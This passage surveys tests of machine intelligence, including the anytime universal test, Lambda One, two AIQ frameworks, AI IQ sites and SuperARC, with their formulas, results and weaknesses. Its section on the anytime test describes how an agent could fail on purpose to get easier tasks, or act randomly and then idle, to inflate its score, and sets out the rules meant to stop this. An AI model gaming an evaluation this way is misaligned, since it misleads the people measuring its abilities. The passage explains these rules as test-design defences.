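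The condition allows irreversible mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong door may permanently lose access to the best part of an environment, as long as its later actions still affect its rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe kept such environments because some real-life mistakes are permanent, and an agent that can undo every mistake has less reason to think ahead.

Environments must also be balanced, which means that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and random agents average zero. AIQ later adopted the zero average. If all rewards were positive, even a random agent would accumulate a higher total by acting for longer. In one example, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the agent presses one of three buttons. It gets +1 if the matching cell holds the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for an empty cell. Four arrangements are equally likely, and the white ball is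 in the first cell in two of them. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average, and always pressing either of the others earns −0.25. Random pressing averages zero, while an agent that always presses the button for the white ball's cell earns 1 every time.

Finally, the environment has to respond quickly, or the test-taker could spend hours waiting. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted Levin's formula, adding the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. A slow environment therefore counts as more complex, and the test is less likely to select it.

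### How the anytime test adapts

The test starts at complexity level 1 and gives the agent one microsecond in the first environment. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an unused environment at or just below the current level.
2. It lets the agent act until time runs out and records the average reward, r.
3. It multiplies the level by 1 + r/2.
4. It makes the next time slot 50% longer.

An agent at level 10 that averages 0.6 moves up to level 13. If it then averages −0.2, it drops to 11.7. The time slots grow quickly enough to suit slow test-takers too. After 34 rounds, or about two seconds in total, each slot lasts about a second, and a person can begin to respond. Whenever the tester stops the test, the score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

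Several rules are meant to prevent cheating. No environment appears twice, so an agent can't profit from memorising one. The difficulty level falls in proportion to the negative reward, so an agent that fails on purpose to get much easier tasks has to take a large negative reward. If the level fell by a fixed amount instead, an agent could alternate between a reward near 1 and one of −0.01, and average about 0.5 without leaving the easiest levels.

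An agent could also preserve a good average by acting quickly at random until it got lucky and then doing nothing. The test therefore discards the most recent actions in proportion to the idle time at the end. If an agent takes ten actions in the first half of its slot and then stops, only the first five count.

The final score may not distinguish between agents of very different ability. Because the level rises after success and falls after failure, each agent could hover around its own limit and earn a similar average reward. The level reached would separate them, but it is not the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected capable agents to keep earning positive rewards at high levels, because complex environments also contain simple patterns. They left later work to confirm that scores would not shrink towards zero in a very long test.

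### Lambda One: people against Q-learning

The anYnt project worked on building such a test between September 2009 and December 2011, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes one prototype, Lambda One, which was neither adaptive nor anytime. Every test-taker went through seven environments of increasing size, with a fixed number of steps in each.

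An environment consists of three to nine cells with random connections between them. The designers avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that would help them on one. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed sequence of moves, which is longer on average in larger environments. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it enters, and Evil leaves a negative one. The test-taker collects the reward in its cell, so it does best by working out which character is Good and predicting where it will go.

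Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the test to 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department. They also ran Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method that Legg and Veness had included in their AIQ study, on the same 20 sets of environments. A full test took 350 steps, or roughly 20 minutes for a person. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so they couldn't tell from appearance which character was Good.

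| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

Q-learning's small lead over people was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), though with only 20 participants, this doesn't prove that the two are equal. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the lead of about −0.05 to +0.09, so people could have been slightly better, but a large human advantage is unlikely.

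The researchers counted this against the test. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the prototypes, Insa Cabrera (2011) proposes checking whether the test gives coherent results for an AI algorithm and whether the gap between different kinds of test-taker matches the real difference in intelligence. Lambda One did reasonably well on the first check, since Q-learning earned lower rewards in more complex environments, as the theory predicts, although complexity explained only about 20% of the variation. Lambda One failed the second because nobody on the project considered Q-learning nearly as intelligent as a person.

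This reasoning relies on a judgement, made before the test, that Q-learning is less intelligent than people. If researchers reject every test on which a machine matches people, no machine can ever pass. The judgement was easy to defend in this case because Q-learning could do none of the other things the participants did every day. It would be harder to defend for a more capable system.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers had tuned Q-learning to this kind of task. They tried 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, for a total of four billion steps in similar environments. The participants had only written instructions. Q-learning started each exercise with no information about the environment, but its settings already suited environments of that type.

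The design favoured Q-learning in other ways too. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that the environments were small enough for it to keep a table of nearly every situation. Good and Evil never reacted to the test-taker, and nothing learned in one exercise helped in the next, which removed an advantage that people normally have. Longer and harder exercises would not necessarily have reversed the result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that participants already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, and that Q-learning improves with more steps.

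The way a test is presented also matters. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) expect people to do much worse if the coloured squares are replaced with a plain string of characters containing the same information. They conclude that Lambda One could still count as universal, since the same task had worked for both people and machines, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly".

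### From one score to a profile of abilities

The project next looked for more realistic environments, including some in which several agents compete or cooperate. Hernández-Orallo also re-examined what makes a task difficult. In the C-test, the program that generates a sequence is also its solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In an interactive task, the environment can be much more complex than the solution. For example, a maze may need a very long description even though an agent can escape by always turning left.

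*C-tests revisited* therefore defines a task's difficulty as the length of the simplest agent that performs it acceptably:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

L(π) is the length of the agent's program, E[R(π, μ)] is its expected result on task μ, from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall that the tester will tolerate. Hernández-Orallo then plots the agent's success against difficulty, which shows, as a single average would not, whether the agent fails only at hard tasks or makes mistakes at every level.

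The definition also limits what an agent can achieve. An agent whose program is 80 bits long can't perform acceptably on any task of difficulty 81, because if it did, the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The curve must therefore drop to zero somewhere, so the area under it is a finite score that needs no extra weighting of easy tasks. For a large neural network, whose program is billions of bits long, the limit is too high to be informative. If difficulty includes running time, as it did in the original C-test, the curve is guaranteed to drop to zero only if the tester limits the number of steps.

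Hernández-Orallo's later work moves further from a single scale for intelligence. A chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes a taxonomy of 14 abilities that may vary independently in AI systems. In 2024 Hernández-Orallo was involved in a tutorial on "measurement layouts", a capability-focused approach to evaluation. Researchers also still use sequence prediction to test machines, and SuperARC applies it to current language models.

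## Two newer tests called AIQ: weighting domains and norming on models

A test with several kinds of task needs a rule for how much each kind counts. Most suites take a plain average, so a developer can raise a system's score by concentrating on the most common kind of task. Two recent projects, both named AIQ but unrelated to Legg and Veness's test, address how to combine and scale scores. Pereyda and Holder, of Washington State University, weight tasks by how complex they are and how much they differ. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapt a clinical intelligence test and propose scoring AI models against other models.

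### Why ten similar tests should not count as ten

Suppose a suite contains ten arithmetic tests and one drawing test. Agent A scores 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.5 on drawing, and agent B the reverse. A averages 0.77 and B averages 0.53. With one test of each kind, both would average 0.65, so A's lead comes entirely from the number of arithmetic tests.

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient*, Pereyda's 2023 doctoral dissertation, proposed a framework to remove this bias, and Pereyda and Holder set out the framework in a 2025 article. It treats each test, or domain, as a point in a space. A domain's distance from the origin represents its complexity, and the distance between two domains represents their dissimilarity. An agent's score is the volume of the region it covers.

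### Measuring complexity with a pool of small networks

The complexity of a domain μ is

C(μ) = ∫₀¹ L(π_V) dV

where π_V is the smallest agent that reaches performance V in the domain, and L is its length. This resembles Hernández-Orallo's definition of difficulty, but it adds up the lengths over every level of performance instead of using one pass mark.

If a network with 1,000 parameters can reach 90% in a domain and only a network with 10,000 can do better, the domain's complexity is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,900. If the small network could reach only 50%, the complexity would be 5,500.

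Since nobody knows how to find the smallest possible agent, Pereyda and Holder train a pool of neural networks with random numbers of layers and nodes. They divide the performance range into 30 bands, record the smallest network in each, and fill any gaps by interpolation or extrapolation.

The most convincing checks used tasks whose relative difficulty was known in advance. Measured complexity rose as the researchers added object classes to an image-recognition task. It stayed constant when they added exact copies of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Entropy, a standard measure of information, grew with every copy. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, stronger gravity raised the measured complexity but lowered the entropy.

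### Measuring distance by mixing two domains

To compare two domains, Pereyda and Holder train a network on mixtures of them, with a share p from one and 1 − p from the other. If V₁ and V₂ are its scores on each domain alone, the dissimilarity is

D(μ₁, μ₂) = ∫₀¹ |V_mix(p) − [pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂]| dp

If a network scores 98% on one domain and 60% on the other, it should score 79% on an even mixture. A score of 69% would leave a gap of 10 points. If the gap shrinks linearly to zero as the mixture approaches either domain alone, the area, and so the dissimilarity, is 0.05.

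Comparing MNIST with itself gave a dissimilarity of 0.00017, close to the correct value of zero. MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave 0.018. Pereyda and Holder take this to mean that the two are closely related, because similar methods work for both. Across versions of CartPole with different gravity, dissimilarity correlated at 0.70 with the difference in gravity.

The measure depends on the network as well as the domains, which Pereyda and Holder list as a limitation. A network large enough to learn both tasks without any loss would show no gap, however little the tasks had in common. This could be a serious obstacle to using the method with large language models, which handle many unrelated tasks at once.

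### Turning the map into a score

The distances between domains fix their directions from the origin, much as a surveyor can locate places from the distances between them. Each domain's point is then

I(π, μ) = ŝ(μ) × C(μ) × V(π, μ)

where ŝ(μ) is the domain's direction and V(π, μ) is the agent's performance from 0 to 1. Poor performance pulls the point towards the origin. The AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points and the origin.

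With two unrelated domains of complexity 1, the shape is a right-angled triangle. Agent A, with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, gets ½ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and so does agent B. Nine exact copies of the arithmetic test would land on a point that the triangle already includes, so both scores would stay at 0.2.

The volume also penalises specialists. An agent that scores 1 in one domain and 0 in the other has an AIQ of 0, while an agent that scores 0.5 in both has an AIQ of 0.125, although both average 0.5.

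Near copies are harder to handle than exact ones. Three points that differ slightly in direction form a very thin three-dimensional shape with almost no volume, so testers have to decide which small differences reflect a real dimension and which are measurement noise. Volumes from suites with different numbers of dimensions are not comparable.

### Weakened networks and altered physics

Pereyda and Holder tried the score on a suite of six domains: four image-recognition sets and two versions of CartPole. They estimated that the suite covers only about two dimensions of intelligence. When they removed nodes from a network, its AIQ generally fell, as it should. But in single-layer networks, AIQ also fell once the number of nodes passed a certain point, while average performance did not.

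Pereyda and Holder also used CartPole3D, which adds a dimension and moving objects to CartPole. It has 16 altered versions, with changes such as a heavier cart, a longer pole or wind. Single-layer networks had an AIQ near zero despite much higher average performance. They conclude that these networks did well only on easy or similar versions. But part of the gap is arithmetic, because in four dimensions an agent that performs half as well everywhere has one-sixteenth of the volume.

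Four outside institutions submitted CartPole3D agents without knowing how the task would be changed. On three of the altered versions, the baseline agent had the lowest average but moved up the ranking under AIQ. Pereyda and Holder suggest that some of the other agents generalise less well than their averages imply. Three versions of one task are limited evidence for that claim, and there was no independent measure of generalisation to show which ranking was right.

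Pereyda and Holder's research used about 950,000 hours of computing time, even though most of the tasks are trivial for modern systems. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of domains, but they found that comparing each domain with only some of the others gives a good approximation in large suites. They have no absolute scale of complexity and no error estimate for it, and they leave tests of large language models to future work.

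### Weighting does not prevent coverage

The framework corrects for similarity between test domains but not between the tests and an agent's training data. Washington State University's AIQ tool runs on open-source tests, including OpenAI Gym and the Obstacle Tower Challenge, which any developer can train agents on. Weighting by complexity could make the problem worse. A domain gets a high weight if networks trained from scratch need many parameters to do well in it, so a model whose training covered that domain would benefit from the high weight without having to adapt.

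The CartPole3D changes were hidden, so the teams could not train on them. This defence worked only once, because Pereyda and Holder's article lists all 16 changes.

Designers of other tests could still use the method to measure how closely a hidden test set resembles its public examples, and so how exposed it is to dense sampling.

### From a clinical IQ test to the AIQ Benchmark

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues made prompts from 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a test widely used in clinical practice. They left out the subtests that require drawing or handling objects. Clinical psychologists scored the answers of six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the human scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

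The models scored from 114 to 145 on verbal comprehension and from 139 to 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which involves picture puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and the others scored between 50 and 58. The high memory scores are hard to compare with a person's because a person has to remember digits after hearing them, while a model that receives them in a text prompt can refer back to them.

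Many results were at the top or bottom of the human scale, so the researchers built the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 new multiple-choice and picture items in nine subtests. Its number sequences have up to 1,600 entries, compared with a maximum of nine in the clinical test. In one easy algebra item, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the test-taker must work out that one triangle balances one cross. Harder items describe several scales, and a parallel subtest presents the same kind of problem in pictures.

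The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested.

| Subtest | Items | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Matching numbers | 18 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing numbers | 18 | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers | 18 | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
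| Sorting numbers and letters | 18 | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing patterns | 45 | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, showed a similarly uneven pattern in visual reasoning, although two of them skipped those subtests because they could not process images.

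Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise the gap between models' scores on algebra in words and algebra in pictures. They suggest that the models' architecture favours language and that scaling alone may not fix this. Their newest results weaken that argument, because the gap fell from 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 points for 3.0 Flash and zero for 3.1 Pro. The models improved more slowly at finding missing parts of pictures, but still gained 26 points from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The researchers mention a lack of visual training data as another possible explanation for the gap.

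The benchmark also shows why weights matter. Vocabulary makes up 43% of the items. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 66% when every item counts equally, but 52% when every subtest counts equally.

### What happens when the average model improves

Human IQ scores describe a person's position relative to other people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues propose periodically re-norming their test against reference models instead. On the usual IQ scale, the calculation would be

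quotient = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a model gets 60 items right out of 100. If the reference models average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its quotient is 115. A few years later the reference models average 70, with the same standard deviation. The old model still gets 60 items right, but its quotient is now 85. If the standard deviation stays the same, a company whose models improve as fast as the average gets the same quotient every year, however capable they become.

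Quotients from different years are therefore comparable only if they use the same norms. A quotient also depends on the choice of reference models. Adding many small models would lower the average and could raise the quotient of every leading model.

Norming also becomes unstable as a test approaches saturation. If the reference models average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, one extra correct answer on an 18-item subtest adds 5.6 percentage points to the raw score and about 42 points to the quotient.

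The benchmark's published results are percentages and odds ratios, not quotients as its name suggests. The odds ratios use Gemini 1.5 Flash as a fixed baseline, which keeps them comparable as newer models arrive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly are about 52 times those of 1.5 Flash, so on an item that 1.5 Flash gets right half the time, 3.1 Pro would succeed about 98% of the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a related approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A statistical model uses the results of AI models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they never took the same test. The scale has no maximum, and new data can slightly shift the scores of old models.

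### New items, familiar tasks

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues created new items, which makes contamination less likely, at least at first, but the tasks are familiar. A developer could easily write a program that generates millions of sequences to reverse or sort, and a model that can run code could solve them with one line. The picture and algebra puzzles are harder to produce, but they also follow rules that a program can use to generate more.

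The vocabulary subtest depends on training-data coverage by design, since nobody can deduce the meaning of "investiture" without having seen the word or a related one. The researchers chose many rare words to make the subtest harder, but the models did about as well on these as on common words; a system trained on trillions of words has usually seen even rare English words.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect the current items to be too easy to track future models and recommend configurable generators that can produce harder ones. Harder items would delay saturation, but a public generator would make dense sampling easier.

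### AI IQ and the case against a single number

The AI IQ website, which the entrepreneur Ryan Shea created, does not actually give language models an IQ test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), it converts results from 12 benchmarks into IQ points using curves that Shea calibrated by hand. It groups them into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, then averages the four:

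IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with an estimated IQ of about 136. The conversion limits how much a model can gain from benchmarks that Shea considers easy or prone to contamination. This corrects for training-data coverage, but it depends on Shea's judgement about each benchmark, not on a measurement of each model's training data. Missing results lower a model's estimated IQ, so the estimate can change when somebody runs another benchmark on the same model.

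Critics quoted by VentureBeat object that AI is "far too jagged" for one number. A model with 130 in all four areas gets an IQ of 130, and so does a model with 160 in two and 100 in the others. The difference could be decisive for someone choosing a model to write software. Others complain that Shea has not published the exact conversions. *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* reports that the site itself calls human IQ a metaphor.

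Another site, Tracking AI, gives models actual IQ puzzles. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.4 Pro and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 145 on the site's ranking based on a Mensa test. Tracking AI also has an unpublished set of questions to limit contamination. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that no model exceeded 130 on that set until GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July 2026. Scores could be lower on the unpublished set because the public questions are contaminated or because the unpublished ones are harder. GPT-5.5 also scored 136 on AI IQ, but that score comes from a completely different set of tasks, so the two have little in common.

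A single number captures something real, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. This is partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

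Zhu then hid each of four benchmarks of professional or practical work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. With the linear methods that fitted best, predictions based on three factors were slightly more accurate than those based on one, so the single factor had left out some useful information. With methods based on decision trees, predictions based on one factor were more accurate.

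Models may have become more specialised since companies began training them to reason at length. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Both samples are small, and Krakauer calls the findings provisional. The 79% in Zhu's later and much larger sample does not suggest a continuing decline, though the benchmarks were different.

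Even when one dimension explains most of the variation in models' scores, the remaining variation can change which model is best for a task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also assigns each model a single capability score, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model. It cites an analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

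Lee gives a more recent example from Epoch AI's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI publishes the separate scores alongside the total, so readers can see the reversal.

A high rank also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee.

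## SuperARC: testing compression and prediction

SuperARC uses one kind of task instead of the many domains of an IQ-style suite. A system receives a sequence of digits and has to supply a program or formula that generates it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues judge the answer by running it and estimating its complexity, so they need no human answers for comparison. They released a first version in March 2025 and published the test in *Nature Communications* in June 2026 as a way to check claims of general intelligence and superintelligence. The C-test also uses sequences, but a system only has to give the next letter. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), ARC-AGI inspired SuperARC, but the two are separate projects and share no tasks.

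In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, the senior researcher, defines superintelligence as a flawless ability to abstract the key features of data and predict whatever is predictable, a standard no human meets.

### From compression to prediction

The argument for SuperARC is that compressing data, finding the program behind it and predicting what comes next are closely linked. The link between compression and prediction is a mathematical result. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, explain that any system that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can also compress data, using −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which it gave probability p. A predictor that gives 90% to the correct digit at every step can store a 100-digit binary sequence in about 15 bits, while one that always gives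 50% needs 100 bits.

Programs can capture patterns that statistical methods miss. For example, the digits of π look statistically random, but a short program can generate them. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction therefore considers every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. If the data come from a computable source, the method's total error stays finite however long the sequence gets. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the method is not computable.

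Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see the same process in science. Newton's laws condensed many observations of the planets, but needed added corrections to account for Mercury's orbit. General relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit and the other observations with one set of equations.

This doesn't prove that a good predictor can write down the rule it uses. A language model might predict a sequence well from patterns stored in its parameters and still fail to state a formula for it, and SuperARC's main score depends on that formula.

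### From a sequence to a score

The version with published rankings, SuperARC-seq, started with 100 binary sequences and 90 sequences of other integers. The researchers ask a model for a formula that reproduces each sequence, run it and check the output. Take 010101010101 as an illustration. Correct answers fall into three classes:

- A print answer copies the sequence, as in `print("010101010101")`.
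- An ordinal answer lists the positions of the 1s: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.
- Any other correct answer counts as capturing a rule, such as "write 01 six times".

Some answers are hard to classify. For example, "Write 1 at every even position" refers only to positions, as an ordinal answer does, but it also captures the pattern.

The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of rule, ordinal and print answers. Wrong answers add nothing. Each δ measures how well the answers in that class compress their sequences. For a single answer it is

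δ = tanh(nBDM(sequence) / nBDM(answer))

Here nBDM estimates complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, and tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1. If the answer is as complex as the sequence, the ratio is 1 and δ is 0.762. If the sequence is 1.5 times as complex as the answer, δ is 0.905. A model that found rules of that quality for every sequence would score 0.905, while one that printed every sequence, with a ratio of 1, would score 0.0076.

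The formula doesn't measure whether a program continues the sequence correctly. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues penalise answers that just print the given digits, because they can't generate further ones, but a rule that fits the given digits and then produces wrong ones can still earn full credit. They tested prediction directly in a separate experiment, using specialised forecasting models instead of chatbots. On patterned binary sequences, Lag-Llama predicted the final digit correctly 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

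### How the researchers estimate complexity

For short strings, they use the Coding Theorem Method (CTM). It runs a very large set of small programs and counts how often each string comes out. Simple strings come out more often, and the estimate is

K(x) ≈ −log₂(share of outputs equal to x)

A string that makes up one in 1,024 outputs therefore has an estimated complexity of 10 bits. The programs are small enough that mathematicians know the longest any of them can run before stopping, so the researchers can safely discard any that run longer.

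The number of programs grows too fast for this to work on long strings. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts them into blocks, looks up each block's CTM value and adds a small charge for repeats:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ]

The sum runs over the distinct blocks, and mᵢ is the number of times block xᵢ occurs. If one block has a complexity of 10 bits and occurs eight times, and another has 12 bits and occurs once, the total is 10 + 3 + 12 = 25 bits. Counting every copy in full would give 92 bits.

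Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that block size can change which sequences BDM ranks as more complex, and that BDM can miss patterns that cross the boundary between blocks. On long sequences, BDM behaves like Shannon entropy, a purely statistical measure. They argue that the models failed mostly on short sequences, where BDM is most accurate, and that the failures were too broad to depend on fine differences in complexity.

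To get nBDM, SuperARC rescales each estimate between the lowest and highest possible values for an object of the same size, because a program carries overhead that would outweigh a short sequence. Another problem is that this rescaling largely removes length from the comparison, even though Kolmogorov complexity measures length. A long, repetitive program could get a better ratio than a short, dense one.

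### Results for 28 language models

The ranking uses only the 100 binary sequences. The table gives the percentage of answers in each class for some of the 28 models and for the reference method.

| System | Rule | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 19 | 0.033 |
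| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 80 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.000 |

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. GPT-4.5 found no rules but came first among the language models because an ordinal answer counts ten times as much as a print. Its δ of 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so by the test's measure its answers were more complex than the sequences. Claude 3.5 found rules for six sequences, more than any other language model, but came fourth. A one-line script that prints its input would have tied for sixth place and beaten 20 of the 28 models.

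Fifteen models, including most of the newest, got all 100 sequences wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as a decline in algorithmic reasoning while scores on human-centred tests rose. King's College London adds that developers may be optimising for such tests. But a loss of ability is unlikely to explain zero out of 100, because a model can answer correctly by copying a short string, as several older models did every time. The newer models may have attempted real formulas and made mistakes, or the checking procedure may have mishandled their answers, and checking the failed answers would show which.

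The wording of the request could also matter. In a related experiment on writing code, the researchers asked ChatGPT only for code "to produce the sequence", not for a short program or one that captures the rule, so a print command was a valid answer. They used the simplest possible prompt because extra information might have steered the model towards better code. This approach shows what a model does by default, but to test its ability, researchers would have to tell it what counts as success.

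The newest models in the ranking, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the results are about a year behind the current generation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues plan to add new models to an online table. Zenil has become less dismissive of language models. In the interview with Nautilus, he describes the view that pattern matching and more data are enough for general intelligence as "more right than I believed at the beginning". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) goes further and describes Fable and Astra as combining language models with symbolic computation, which makes them better candidates for this kind of reasoning. A system that can run code could search through small programs itself, as CTM does.

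### Why the ranking leaves out integer sequences

Models scored much higher when the test included the 90 integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to training-data coverage, since a model that has seen the Fibonacci numbers many times can recall the formula without working it out. They therefore restricted the ranking to binary sequences, which are less likely to appear in training data.

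That is a reasonable precaution, but it also removed the items on which the models did best. The models may have done better on them because of memorisation, or because a rule can be easier to find from the gaps and ratios between integers than from a short string of zeros and ones. Integer sequences made from newly invented rules would separate the two explanations, since a model could find the rule but could not have memorised the sequence.

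Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues classify their binary sequences as either random or "climbers", which are unusually simple for their length. Printing a random sequence is close to the best possible answer, but the formula gives print answers a hundredth of the weight it gives rules.

### The reference method's advantage

The perfect score of 1.000 belongs to CTM/BDM, the researchers' own method, which they write "would achieve" it "by design". They list AIXI, the incomputable ideal agent, in the same row. The score is better understood as the top of the scale than as a result from running the method on the same test as the other systems.

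CTM/BDM also has an advantage because the researchers use BDM to score the answers. CTM builds its table by running small programs and recording the strings they produce, so the method can look up a program for any short test sequence that appears in the table. The researchers would call this memorisation if a language model did it. They reply that BDM also combines small programs to explain longer sequences, and that the reference method searches for actual programs instead of relying on BDM estimates.

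A later experiment by Zenil and colleagues is a fairer comparison because each method had to predict bits it had not seen. They gave each method the first 16 bits from each of 48 hidden programs and asked for the next 64. A small neural network trained to predict the next bit got 54.4% right, little better than guessing. The researchers then listed candidate programs that fitted the 16 bits and averaged their predictions. Giving every candidate equal weight produced 74.8% accuracy, while weighting them by BDM produced 64.3%. But BDM recovered the exact program more often, in 27.1% of cases compared with 16.7%.

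This supports the claim that an explicit search for programs helps with prediction. It gives less support to BDM as the measure of complexity, since predictions were better on average when complexity was ignored. Zenil and colleagues accept that their results do not show any one complexity measure to be the best.

### Do language models compress without writing programs?

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that next-word training yields more than statistical matching, because a network has to learn to infer which process is generating a text in order to predict text from many different sources. With enough capacity and ideal training, its predictions would match those of a method that weighs every candidate process. They cite experiments in which networks matched this method on non-trivial sources, and others in which models trained on text compressed other kinds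 of data competitively. They also cite evidence that leading language models violate a condition this kind of inference must satisfy, and they attribute the violation to the gap between ideal and actual training.

Zenil and colleagues tested the idea on 26 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. They compared each model with a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A weighted mixture of programs that gives this predictor a 10% weight can never fall more than log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits behind it. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best language model fell 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

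So none of the models matched that mixture. But on sequences of up to 256 digits, the three best stayed about 7 to 13 bits behind it. A mixture that gave the simple predictor less weight would do the same. The researchers limit their conclusion to these sequences and this way of presenting digits. Much larger models could behave differently.

### Short sequences and general intelligence

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues present compression as necessary for comprehension but don't claim that it is sufficient for intelligence. They write that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour. *AGI imagined*, by contrast, treats taking part in a society's norms as essential to general intelligence.

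Even if compression is necessary, it doesn't follow that a system must write formulas for short binary strings. The researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks, although people could solve them in principle. If most people did badly, a low score would not distinguish a machine from a generally intelligent person. The researchers call for more experiments on how well people predict such sequences.

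Other evidence from the same period also makes it hard to interpret a near-zero score as a lack of abstraction. According to Nautilus, a ChatGPT model supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old mathematical problem a few months before the paper came out. The article doesn't identify the version, so the result can't be compared directly with the score of a model in the ranking. Zenil responds that systems with such results are no longer pure language models, because they work with symbolic tools. That may explain how they succeed, but a test of general intelligence should be able to measure the whole system, including its tools.

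### Training on generated sequences

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that SuperARC resists contamination because testers can easily generate new sequences and keep making them more complex. But developers can generate sequences too, so they could still train a model on a dense sample of them.

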